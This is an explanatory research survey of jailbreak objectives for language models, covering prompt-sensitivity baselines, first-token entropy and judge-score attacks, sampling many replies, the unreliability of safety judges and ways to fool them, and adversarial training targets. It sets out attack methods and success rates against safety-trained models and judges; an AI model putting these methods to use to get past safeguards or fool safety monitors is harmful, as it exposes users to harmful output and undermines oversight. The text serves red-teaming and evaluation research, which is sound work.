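If harmless rewording alters a reply's probability as much as an attack does, a high score means little. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, measured this for eight open models. They wrote 20 versions of each question with spelling errors, 20 with a different layout or template, and 20 paraphrases. For each pair of versions, they took the reply to one and calculated how its log-probability changed under the other:

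sensitivity = average of |log p(reply | other version) − log p(reply | own version)| / number of tokens in the reply

The table gives the results for two versions of one model on MMLU's multiple-choice questions and on Alpaca, a set of open-ended instructions.

| Model and questions | Spelling errors | Different template | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, multiple choice | 0.08 | 1.12 | 0.16 |
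| Llama 2 7B Chat, multiple choice | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Llama 2 7B, open-ended | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, open-ended | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.66 |

These per-token averages add up to large changes over a whole reply. The open-ended replies were 30 tokens long, so 0.66 per token comes to about 20. That corresponds to a change in the reply's probability by a factor of roughly 400 million, even though the paraphrase has the same meaning as the original request. An attacker who maximised the own-response loss could therefore increase it a lot just by rephrasing the request.

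Showing the model one solved example reduced its sensitivity considerably. On multiple-choice questions, Llama 2 7B's sensitivity to paraphrases fell from 0.16 to 0.035. The example may have settled the form of the answer, leaving fewer competing wordings.

The score does tend to follow meaning. Chatterjee and colleagues found that it was lower when the replies to different versions of a prompt had similar embeddings. But they grouped the results and plotted averages, which show the general trend but not how often individual cases depart from it. They also point out that a reply's probability can change substantially even when the model writes the same string for both prompts. They want their index to count this as sensitivity, since the model's confidence has changed. For an attacker, it would be a false success because the user receives the same text.

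Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer an explanation for why rewording has such large effects. They use a straight-line approximation to bound the change in a token's log-probability:

|change in log-probability| ≤ length of the gradient × distance between the two prompts' internal representations

In an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the representations of pictures in the same class moved closer together through most of the network. In Llama 3.2 3B, the representations of two prompts with the same meaning moved apart, from a distance of nearly zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The bound was therefore too loose to guarantee that the two log-probabilities would be close. When Liu and Chu made the representations identical at a chosen layer, the sensitivity fell.

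The evidence for a contrast with image classifiers is weaker than it looks. Liu and Chu rescaled the image representations to length 1, so no two of them can be more than 2 apart. The distance of 70 must therefore come from representations they did not rescale, and part of the growth may reflect longer vectors in later layers. A loose upper bound also allows large changes but does not prove that they occur.

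### Comparing whole distributions

Sampling many replies to each prompt avoids depending on one recorded string, but harmless changes to the prompt can still affect the results. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked Llama 3 8B whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great. It answered "Yes" with a probability of 0.870 when the prompt gave his name as "RA Fisher" and 0.948 when it gave "R.A. Fisher", so greedy decoding would give "Yes" to both. With 168,700 replies to each prompt, chance could not explain the difference in probability. One description of the experiment also changes "great" to "a great man", so the full stops may not account for the whole difference.

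They conclude that a difference can be statistically significant and still not matter to the user. Their remedy is to collect a set of prompts that the user considers equivalent and estimate the probability of "Yes" for each. The test then flags an altered prompt only if its probability is far from that of every equivalent prompt:

test score = smallest |p(Yes | altered prompt) − p(Yes | equivalent prompt)|

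Comparing the replies to an altered prompt with the replies to equivalent prompts gives the attacker a baseline, since an attack has to change the replies more than ordinary rewording does. But with more equivalent prompts and the same number of replies to each, a poor estimate for one of them is more likely to fall close to the estimate for the altered prompt by chance and hide a real effect. The analysis covers only yes-or-no replies, where wording is not an issue.

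For free text, Rauba and colleagues compare the embeddings of sampled replies. They asked nine models a healthcare question, with and without an instruction to play a role. They expected four medical roles, such as doctor and nurse, to leave the replies much the same, and four non-medical roles, such as comedian and child, to change them. None of the medical roles had a significant effect on GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, but two non-medical roles did for GPT-4 and three did for GPT-3.5. For Gemma 2 9B, three medical roles had significant effects and no non-medical role did. With 72 comparisons, a few would be significant by chance alone, so any single result is weak evidence.

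Whether a shift in the response is a fault depends on how the model should have responded. In another test, Rauba and colleagues changed details of a patient's record before asking for advice on heart disease. The advice should stay the same if only the patient's name changes, but it may need to change if the cholesterol level does. The researchers couldn't tell these cases apart from the replies alone, so they sorted the changes in advance. This sorting requires some of the human judgement that a label would supply, but it is easier than writing every correct reply. Michel and colleagues similarly required attacks on translation models to preserve the meaning of the source text.

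When a request is clearly harmful, the recorded reply is usually a refusal, which the attacker wants to move away from. The own-response loss then gives the attack a useful direction, but like a score for "I can't", it also rewards switching to a different refusal.

### Aiming at a reply the model might give

Attackers can also reverse the procedure and use a reply sampled from the model as the target. Such a reply is easier to reach. Raising an opening's probability from one in a thousand to near certainty lowers its loss by 6.9, while raising it from one in ten billion requires the loss to fall by 23.

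Zhu and colleagues partly used this idea when they replaced the stock phrase with openings suited to each model. Other models wrote the candidate openings, and the researchers favoured those that the attacked model was already fairly likely to produce. They also counted several openings at once by adding their probabilities, much as Kuhn and colleagues add the probabilities of different wordings of the same meaning.

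In *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025) take the target from the attacked model's own samples and replace it as the search changes what the model is likely to write. They report success on all 100 test requests for each of 40 open models. On the four models they used for comparison, the strongest earlier methods averaged 53.2%. The result doesn't show how much the sampled targets help, because the attack also adapts its length and the amount of searching. The paper also judges success by largely the same criteria as it uses to score and select targets, which may inflate the reported success rate.

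An attacker can use probability to find replies the model could be made to give, but not to judge which of them are useful. The easiest reply to elicit with a harmful request is normally a refusal. Both methods therefore need a second criterion, based on a judgement about content, to pick out the replies the attacker wants.

### Spreading out the first token

Beyer and colleagues propose an objective that needs no recorded reply, target or judge during the search. The attacker maximises the entropy of the first token, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability:

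entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …), with one term per permitted token

It is zero when one token is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The list of permitted tokens excludes tokens that would spoil the reply, such as the end-of-text token.

Suppose a model can open its reply to a harmful request in four ways, and "I" and "Sorry" both lead to refusals.

| | No attack | Attack that swaps one refusal for another | Attack that spreads the openings |
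|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| "Sorry" | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| "Here" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| "To" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Loss on "I" | 0.04 | 3.91 | 1.39 |
| Entropy | 0.21 | 0.21 | 1.39 |

The loss on the recorded opening rewards the swap, even though the swap doesn't change the chance of a refusal. The entropy stays the same under the swap and rises only when other openings gain probability. A model trained to refuse puts most of its probability on a few openings, so spreading that probability over more openings almost always makes a refusal less likely.

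Beyer and colleagues compared this objective with the affirmative-response objective on 100 harmful requests, using GCG for both searches. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1, and an attack counted as successful if any reply scored above 0.5. The table gives success rates after 250 search steps.

| Model | One reply, affirmative | One reply, entropy | 50 replies, affirmative | 50 replies, entropy |
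|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 6% | 87% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 29% | 79% | 84% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2% | 1% | 11% | 7% |
| Llama 2 7B trained to recover from harmful openings | 4% | 1% | 52% | 55% |

With a single reply, the entropy objective does worse on every model, as expected, because it makes many openings possible without making any of them reliable. With 50 replies, the two objectives perform about equally. The smaller gaps could be due to chance because there were only 100 requests.

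The entropy objective works faster than the affirmative objective. After five steps on Llama 3.1 8B, it succeeded on 64% of requests with 50 replies, compared with 46% for the affirmative objective. Sampling 50 replies without attacking the prompt also gave 46%, so five steps of optimizing for the stock phrase apparently didn't help. Beyer and colleagues suggest starting with the entropy objective and switching to the affirmative one later.

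Beyer and colleagues also report that the harmful replies read more naturally and keep each model's usual style. Unlike the affirmative objective, which prescribes the opening, the entropy objective leaves the wording to the model. Raising the sampling temperature would also add variety, but it affects every token, and the text soon becomes incoherent. When they applied the entropy objective beyond the first token, the results did not improve and some replies became incoherent.

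The last model in the table comes from Qi and colleagues, who trained it to return to a refusal after a harmful opening. Beyer and colleagues conjecture that this training covered too narrow a range of openings, and that the entropy objective elicits openings outside that range. But the affirmative objective succeeded almost as often on that model, so the experiment gives little support to this explanation.

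The spread of the model's responses does not reliably show whether they are harmful. "Here" may open a harmful answer, a harmless one or an explanation of why the model won't help, and the entropy is the same in all three cases. A prompt that made the model begin every reply with "Here" and then give a harmful answer would have an entropy of zero, the worst possible score. The objective is therefore not consistent. It succeeds when refusals have most of the probability and some of the other replies are harmful. On a question about the capital of France, it might only vary how the model begins a sentence about Paris.

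The judge's scores in the same study are consistent with this. Replies fell roughly into three groups: refusals, compliant but incomplete or irrelevant answers, and harmful answers. As GCG optimized the affirmative objective on Llama 3.1 8B, refusals became rarer, but the non-refusals were no more likely to be highly harmful. Beyer and colleagues at first attributed this to the stock phrase, but they found very similar curves for the judge-based objective of Geisler and colleagues and do not settle on an explanation.

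## Can a judge of the reply replace the label?

An attacker can maximise the entropy of the first token without reading any replies, but someone still has to check afterwards whether any replies were harmful. In most studies this is done by a judge, which can be a person but is usually a language model that reads the request and the reply and gives a score. An attacker can also maximise that score during the search. The judge then serves both purposes that the true label serves for images, guiding the attack and counting its successes.

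### The average score as an objective

A model can answer one prompt in many ways, so Geisler and colleagues weight the score of each reply by its probability:

expected score = sum of p(reply | prompt) × score(reply), over all possible replies

If the judge gives every harmful reply a 1 and every other reply a 0, the expected score is the probability of a harmful reply. This also holds for scores in between if the judge is calibrated, which means, for example, that 70% of the replies it scores 0.7 are harmful.

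The objective can target properties other than harm. In the example about the capital of France, a judge could give 1 to any reply that names the wrong city. The expected score would be 0.05 before either attack. It would stay at 0.05 after the attack that only changes the wording and rise to 0.20 after the attack that favours Lyon. The loss on "Paris." and the KL divergence both ranked these two attacks in the wrong order.

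A judge that is given the original request can also assign a zero to a reply that is an irrelevant joke, which a refusal score would count as compliance. The expected score is therefore a consistent objective as long as the judge's scores are correct.

### A gradient for sampled text

In an image classifier, every step from pixel to loss is smooth, so a small change to a pixel makes a small change to the loss. Text generation includes a sampling step, which is not smooth. If an attack raises a token's probability from 0.30 to 0.31, the model will usually still draw the same token, and the judge will give the same score. Occasionally the model draws a different token, and the score jumps. The score of a single sampled reply therefore has no useful gradient.

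The expected score does have one, because it depends on the probabilities, which change smoothly. Its gradient is the sum, over all replies, of the score times the gradient of the reply's probability. Nobody can list all the replies, but for any quantity p,

gradient of p = p × gradient of log p

and the extra factor of p turns the sum into an average over replies that the model itself would write:

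gradient of expected score = average of score(reply) × gradient of log p(reply | prompt)

An attacker can estimate this average by sampling a few replies. This is the REINFORCE estimator, which Williams introduced in 1992 for reinforcement learning, where it adjusts a model's weights. Geisler and colleagues hold the weights fixed and apply the gradient to the prompt. The judge's score is just a number that multiplies the gradient attackers already compute for a fixed phrase, so the attacker doesn't need a gradient through the judge.

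The estimate is noisy when there are few samples. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average score of the sampled replies, reduces the noise. The table shows the weight given to each of two sampled replies.

| Scores of the two replies | Weights without a baseline | Weights with the average as baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | +0.5 and −0.5 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

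In the top row, the attacker changes the prompt to make the reply scoring 1 more likely and the reply scoring 0 less likely. Without the baseline, the attacker would learn nothing from the reply scoring 0. Geisler and colleagues instead compare each reply with the average of the others, which here gives weights of +1 and −1 and moves the prompt in the same direction.

The bottom row shows the usual start of an attack on a safety-trained model, because nearly every sampled reply is a refusal. Geisler and colleagues adjust the baseline slightly so that the attack still moves away from refusals when every reply is one. They also add the standard affirmative phrase to the samples as an example for the attack to move toward.

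The affirmative-response objective is a special case. Suppose the attacker never samples from the model, uses "Sure, here is" as the only reply, and gives it a score of 1. Without a baseline, the estimate then equals the gradient of the log-probability of that phrase. Geisler and colleagues therefore describe the older objective as a biased estimate of theirs, since it ignores what the model actually writes.

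Their own estimate is biased too. It uses at most four replies, only one of which is a random sample. The others are the starting phrase, the greedy reply, and the most probable harmful reply found so far. On Llama 3 8B, adding the random sample to the phrase left the success rate at about 35%. Adding the harmful reply raised it to 56%, and adding the greedy reply raised it to 73%. The final test scored only greedy replies, so part of the last gain may come from optimising the same reply that was tested, although Geisler and colleagues say they tried to avoid choices that help only for that reason.

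### What the judge's score achieved

The table gives success rates on 200 harmful requests for GCG, the search by token swaps, with each objective.

| Model | Fixed phrase | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% |

The gain depends on the search method as well as the objective. With a version of projected gradient descent adapted to text, the success rate rose only from 57% to 69% on Llama 3 and from 17% to 22% on Llama 2.

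The rise against circuit breakers, from 2% to 23% on all requests and to 50% on a selected subset, should be read with some caution. The protected model tends to stutter late in its replies, which may make them harder to judge.

The judge's scores were nearly always close to 0 or 1, so a prompt that brought the model a little closer to a harmful reply scored no better, much as early progress barely showed in the softmax probability in Carlini and Wagner's image attacks. Geisler and colleagues partly solved this problem by also scoring the first 20, 40 and 80 tokens of each reply.

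*NonTextual Target Attack* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also drops the fixed phrase and instead maximises a safety model's estimate that the reply is unsafe. It reports an average success rate of 96.8%.

### From refusal phrases to judge models

All these percentages depend on how the researchers identified successful attacks. Schwinn and colleagues note that for an image, it is enough to check whether the predicted label has changed. For text, the attack success rate is the share of requests for which the judge scores at least one reply above a threshold, usually 0.5.

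Early studies searched each reply for stock refusal phrases and counted any reply without one as a success. Others used classifiers for toxic language. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, points out that toxicity is a poor measure of success, because a reply can be offensive without answering the request, and a dangerous answer can be polite.

Early counts of successful attacks could be misleading. One paper had reported that translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic worked against GPT-4 43% of the time. When Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce this result in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, the replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

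Two judges from 2024 became standard. *HarmBench* (2024) is a benchmark of harmful requests that comes with its own classifier, a version of Llama 2 13B that gives a yes-or-no answer. Its developers trained it on GPT-4's judgements, and it agreed with human labels about as well as GPT-4 did. StrongREJECT, the judge of Souly and colleagues, gives a graded score:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

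"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A language model rates how specific and how convincing the reply is from 1 to 5, and the formula rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1. A reply rated 4 for being specific and 2 for being convincing scores (0.75 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.5. An incoherent reply scores zero, the same as a refusal.

Souly and colleagues asked five people to rate 1,361 replies produced with 17 jailbreak methods. In the table, the average error is the judge's score minus the human score, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The rank correlation measures how closely the judge's ranking of the 17 methods matches the human ranking, from −1 for the reverse order to 1 for the same order.

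| Judge | Average error | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.484 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4 asked to rate harm | +0.208 | 0.157 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT, rubric | +0.012 | 0.846 |
| StrongREJECT, small trained model | −0.023 | 0.900 |

Searching replies for refusal phrases tended to rank the attack methods in the wrong order. Souly and colleagues explain that methods that get past a model's safety training also tend to make the model less capable. An attack can therefore remove nearly all refusals without producing useful replies.

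### How often do judges agree with people?

Souly and colleagues tested their own judge, so comparisons by others are more informative. Mu ran six judges on two sets of human-labelled replies, using the same underlying language model for the five that need one. On 400 replies that included refusals, StrongREJECT matched the human labels 89.5% of the time and HarmBench 88.3%. The best judge was JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It matched the labels 92.3% of the time and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the failed attacks.

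The other set held 330 replies, none of them refusals, and people had labelled 73 as successes. JADES agreed with these labels on 95.2% of the replies and StrongREJECT on 93.0%. The judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark agreed on 85.5%, but a judge that called every attack a failure would have reached 78%. When the JailbreakBench judge reported a success, it was right only 64.7% of the time. This figure, its precision, matters most for an attack success rate, because every false alarm counts as a success. Mu also warns that each set came from a team that had built one of the judges, so the labels may reflect that team's idea of success.

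*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. The researchers collected 6,642 human labels for replies from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a balanced sample, where guessing gives 50%, the judges' average accuracy was below 60%. The HarmBench classifier was only 45% accurate on Llama 3.1 8B's replies to plain harmful requests.

The choice of replies explains much of the difference. People labelled only replies that StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful, which left out the easy refusals. Suppose a judge recognises all 800 refusals in a set of 1,000 replies and guesses on the other 200. Its accuracy is 90% on the whole set but 50% on those 200, and the number of successes counted for an attack depends on its verdicts on the 200.

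Refusals can't be the whole explanation, since Mu's second set had none and the best judges still did well. Those replies all came from GPT-4o mini, while *A Coin Flip for Safety* includes a model with a billion parameters and attacks that scramble the prompt, which can produce garbled text. Mu also used a newer language model inside most of the judges. Model size may be part of the explanation, because the judges in the audit did slightly worse on replies from the smaller models.

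*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) falls between the two. Two people labelled 240 replies and then settled their differences. The sample deliberately included many replies on which automatic judges had disagreed. They labelled 108 replies as ambiguous or partial compliance. On the 132 clear cases, GPT-4o matched the human label 103 times and Llama Guard, a safety classifier, 102 times. So each judge was wrong on more than a fifth of the clear cases in this difficult sample.

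### Adversarial examples for the judge

A judge model is itself a classifier, so attackers can target it too. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 100 replies, half of them harmful, and altered them without making their labels wrong. In one test, a language model retold each reply as a story. A human annotator labelled the new versions without seeing the old labels, and the two sets of labels matched in every case. In another test, the researchers added harmless text before and after each reply. The table gives the share of harmful replies that each judge missed.

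| Judge | Original replies | Retold as a story | Harmless text added |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 100% |

WildGuard was the most accurate judge on the original replies but failed completely on the padded ones. HarmBench withstood that padding, but when Eiras and colleagues appended longer and longer harmless text, the share of harmful replies it missed rose to 94%. A judge's agreement with people on ordinary replies therefore doesn't show how it will behave under attack, just as a classifier's accuracy on clean photographs doesn't show how robust it is.

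Misses like these make a model look safer than it is. The same four judges also wrongly flagged 10% to 22% of the harmless original replies, which makes a model look less safe than it is. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that a judge's resistance to manipulation depends strongly on the model used and the wording of its instructions, so two studies that both used a language model as judge may have used judges that differ greatly in how easily they are fooled.

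The original image attack also works on judges. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) changed pictures within a max-norm budget so that judges rated them as better or safer than they were. Part of their objective raises the probability that the judge answers "Yes" to simple questions about the picture. This is the affirmative-response objective again, but it fits judges better because, for some of them, the probability of "Yes" is the score.

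### One reply or many?

Even a perfect judge can only score the replies it receives, and many studies give it one greedy reply per request. If a harmful reply has a 1% chance each time, a single sample will probably miss it, but the chance of seeing it at least once in 100 samples is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63, or 63%

The chance of getting such a reply at least once in 500 samples is over 99%. A researcher who tests with greedy decoding could miss it however often they repeat the test, but a system with many users will produce it regularly.

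Beyer and colleagues compared greedy replies with random samples, using StrongREJECT as the judge. Across their experiments, attacks succeeded on 16.4% of greedy replies and 14.1% of single samples, a difference that could be due to chance. Sampling repeatedly had a larger effect, raising the success rates of existing attacks by up to 37 percentage points with the same total computation.

Sampling also takes little computation. One step of GCG takes about as much as generating 90 replies of 256 tokens each. The usual attack uses nearly all its computation on hundreds of these steps, and then only one reply is checked. Beyer and colleagues found that an attacker can achieve the same harm with the least computation by stopping the search much earlier and sampling 100 to 200 replies.

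The table compares GCG using the fixed phrase with GCG using the judge-based objective of Geisler and colleagues.

| Model | Fixed phrase, one reply | Fixed phrase, 50 replies | Judge-based, one reply | Judge-based, 50 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25% | 73% | 37% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 65% | 37% | 68% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 3% | 12% | 4% | 13% |
| Llama 2 7B trained to recover from harmful openings | 6% | 37% | 12% | 54% |

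Under the fixed-phrase attack, Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 when the judge sees one reply and less safe when it sees 50. Both rankings are valid because they measure different things, so a success rate means little unless the researcher reports the number of replies behind it. In a separate comparison by Beyer and colleagues, the one with the entropy objective, GCG with the fixed phrase reached 87% and 79% on the top two models, so gaps of a few points here are not reliable.

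If sampling accounts for so much of an attack's success, the search may contribute less than it seems to. Beyer and colleagues compared the prompt from each step of five attacks with the prompt from the first step. Only GCG produced consistently better prompts as it went on. PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, improved less. AutoDAN and BEAST, which like GCG did not use a judge's score, each improved on only one of the four models, although AutoDAN starts from hand-written templates that already worked well on two of them. An attack that samples a reply at every step can therefore appear to improve simply because it has had more tries.

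In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, harmfulness as labeled by people stayed roughly level as the attacks progressed. This fits the earlier finding that GCG mostly removes refusals without making the other replies more harmful. But people labeled only flagged replies, so their labels don't capture the refusals that the search eliminated. The labels are therefore not evidence that the search is useless to an attacker, who gains whenever a refusal turns into an answer.

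### When more tries also mean more false alarms

Image researchers also repeat their attacks, sometimes many thousands of times on one picture. They check each result by comparing the classifier's answer with the true label. This check is exact, so further attempts can reveal real errors without creating false ones.

Each additional reply gives the judge another chance to raise a false alarm. Suppose a model gives 50 harmless replies to a request, and the judge wrongly flags 5.8% of harmless replies, the rate Mu measured for JADES. If the errors were independent, there would be a 95% chance that the judge flags at least one of the 50, and the attack would then count as a success. The real figure will differ, since plain refusals are easier to judge and replies to the same prompt resemble each other. But a judge accurate enough for one reply per request may be far too inaccurate for thousands.

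Best-of-N, an attack that sends up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request, is the most exposed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for false alarms by multiplying each success rate by the judge's precision:

corrected success rate = reported success rate × share of flagged replies that people also call harmful

In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest after it. The correction does not account for harmful replies that the judge did not flag, and it suits tests that stop at the first flagged reply.

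Beyer and colleagues checked whether false alarms explained their gains. Two people labelled 400 replies that StrongREJECT had flagged. They agreed with the judge on 59% of the greedy replies, and on 54% of the replies that were the only flagged one in a run with many samples. The judge's precision was thus poor in both settings, but only slightly worse with sampling. A run with several flagged replies is more reliable evidence, because at 54% precision, three flagged replies include at least one truly harmful reply 90% of the time if the judge's errors are independent.

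After their correction, the success rate of the fixed-phrase attack on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 32% to 25% with one reply, and only from 65% to 62% with 50. These corrected rates are uncertain, because the stated precision is 59% but the corrected single-reply figures in their table imply about 79%. With a precision of 59%, the single-reply rate would be 19%, which would make the advantage of sampling larger, so the conclusion still holds.

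The assumption of independent errors is a more serious weakness. For some requests in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. If a judge misreads a certain kind of reply, judging ten such replies tells us little more than judging one. For the same reason, combining several judges did not solve the problem. Keeping only the 41 requests that judges handled best raised their average accuracy to 70%, but a benchmark of easily judged requests may leave out subtle harms, such as propaganda.

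### When the same judge guides and counts

Geisler and colleagues used the HarmBench classifier both to steer their attack and to count its successes. An attacker who maximises a judge's score may find prompts whose replies the judge wrongly marks as successes, and a count made with the same judge would include those errors. Image classifiers don't have this problem, because people supply the label and the attack can't change it.

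Part of the answer is that the gain remains when a different judge counts the successes. Beyer and colleagues still used HarmBench to guide the attack but counted successes with StrongREJECT. The judge-based attack still led on all four models, by 1 to 12 percentage points with one reply per request and by 1 to 17 with 50 replies. Huang and colleagues also report that attacks guided by one safety model still count as successes when other judges score the replies.

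The lead is smaller than the 9 to 38 points Geisler and colleagues reported, as expected if some of the original gain came from the judge's errors. But the two studies attacked mostly different models, and Beyer and colleagues ran the search for half as many steps, so the change of judge may not explain the whole difference.

Different judges can also make the same mistakes, so a second judge is not a fully independent check. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, when every other judge had misjudged a reply, the remaining one was usually wrong too. In the three cases with the clearest figures, its accuracy was 51% to 59% overall but 17% to 30% on those replies. An attack that exploits one judge may therefore work on another.

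People can find out whether the judge-based attack produces more false alarms than the others by labelling a sample of flagged replies for each attack separately. The human check by Beyer and colleagues could not show this because it pooled all attacks and applied the same precision to each. *A Coin Flip for Safety* has labels for each attack and gives a hint that the judge-based attack might produce more. On replies from Llama 3.1 8B, a judge called JailJudge separated harmful from harmless replies worst for the judge-based attack, with an AUROC of 0.48, and best for the fixed-phrase attack, with 0.64. Guessing would score 0.5, so JailJudge performed poorly on both.

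## What should a model be trained to say under attack?

Like an attack, adversarial training needs an objective, because the trainer has to decide which output the model should give to an altered input.

For an image classifier, Mądry and colleagues wrote the whole procedure as one min-max problem:

choose the weights that minimise the average over training images of [the maximum of loss(altered image, true label) over all permitted changes]

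The part in square brackets is the ordinary image attack. In practice, the trainer attacks a batch of images using the current weights, adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, and repeats with the next batch. Both steps use the same label and the same loss, which the attacker tries to raise and the trainer tries to lower.

### Images keep their label

In adversarial training, each altered image gets the label of its original, so nobody has to label it by hand. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to a model that can request labels for new points, with the copying rule replacing the human labeller. The rule is safe because the perturbation budget keeps each altered image close to its original.

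"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" trained a network on MNIST digits, giving equal weight to the loss on the original digits and on digits altered by the fast gradient sign method. The error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network was still 81.4% confident, on average, in its remaining mistakes. Training on random changes of the same size left the error rate at 86.2% or higher.

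The 17.9% comes from a one-step attack, the kind the network was trained on. Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on single steps towards the least likely class, and it remained vulnerable to iterated attacks. The table compares its accuracy with an ordinary network's, with budgets in grey levels.

| Attack used in the test | Ordinary network, ε = 2 | Trained network, ε = 2 | Ordinary network, ε = 16 | Trained network, ε = 16 |
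|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 30.8% | 73.5% | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Many steps towards the least likely class | 23.3% | 29.1% | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Many steps away from the true label | 31.4% | 30.0% | 25.9% | 23.2% |

The training raised the network's accuracy against the one-step attack almost to the 77.6% it reached on unaltered images. The trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one against an attack that took many steps away from the true label. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterated attacks and gained nothing, possibly because their network was too small. Mądry and colleagues succeeded in training on iterated attacks a year later, using the much smaller CIFAR-10 images.

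One-step training has since improved. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) starts from a fast method whose robustness collapsed in about half of its training runs, and adds a safeguard against the collapse. None of the four runs with the safeguard collapsed, and the networks classified 50.5% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. In the paper's comparison, only a multi-step method that needs several times as much computation did better.

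### How robust are image classifiers now?

RobustBench publicly ranks attack-resistant classifiers by testing them with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and lowers a classifier's score if anyone finds a stronger attack. In April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 classifier correctly classified 73.7% of images when an attacker could change every pixel value by up to 8/255, and 93.7% of unaltered images. The network of Mądry and colleagues scored 44.0% under attack, and an ordinary network scored zero.

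In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) call adversarial robustness a simple, long-studied and still unsolved problem. They trained the leading classifier with 300 million extra synthetic images. A competing classifier reached 75.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack reduced that to 73.1%.

Making a classifier robust also lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 attack-resistant CIFAR-10 classifiers with ordinary ones. The resistant classifiers averaged 87.5% accuracy on unaltered images, 12 points below the best ordinary classifier. The gap was 7.6 points between networks of the same or a similar design. The newest of the 98 resistant classifiers dates from 2024.

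These numbers are disappointing after more than a decade of work, but they are easy to interpret because everyone agrees on what the classifier should have answered.

### A harmful request has no label to copy

When an attacker rewrites a harmful request so that a chat model answers it, a trainer can't copy the correct reply from the original request, because there is no single correct reply. According to *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026), a classifier's label should stay the same when the input changes slightly, whereas a language model should avoid harmful output whatever prompt it receives.

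Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, write this goal as a min-max problem too:

choose the weights that minimise the average over harmful requests of [the maximum of p(compliant reply | altered request) over all altered requests]

This formula is close to what the developer wants, but it only specifies what the model should not write. A model that replied to everything with silence, gibberish or a refusal would score perfectly. The trainer therefore also has to choose a target output for the model to produce instead, and that choice affects how the model treats harmless users as well as attackers.

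### One refusal for everything

The simplest target is a fixed sentence. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, always used "Sorry, I can't do that." Each training example pairs a harmful request with this safe reply and with a harmful reply that the model should avoid. The loss has two terms:

loss = −log p(safe reply | attacked request) + log p(harmful reply | attacked request)

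Lowering the first term makes the refusal more likely, and lowering the second makes the harmful reply less likely. The attack used in training makes the harmful reply more likely. It does not directly maximise the loss on the correct output (here, the safe reply), as the image attack does.

Searching for real words at every training step would be very slow, so the attack used in training made small continuous changes to the request's embeddings instead. Training took about 1/299 of the computation of an earlier method that swapped tokens. No user could type the altered embeddings, but the trained models also resisted attacks made of real text. Ebrahimi and colleagues had seen only a modest benefit of this kind when they trained a news classifier on small embedding changes.

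*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) still uses one fixed sentence as the safe reply to every harmful input: "Sorry, I can't do that."

Hu and colleagues found that models trained this way still failed on ordinary rewordings, such as a request translated or put in the past tense. Embedding changes cover only inputs near each training prompt, and a reworded prompt may be far from it. Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), trains on a wider set of prompts. A diffusion language model learns prompts and replies together, so it can generate prompts that a given reply would naturally answer. Hu and colleagues used one to generate 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours, kept the 16 most effective for each, and applied the embedding attack to those.

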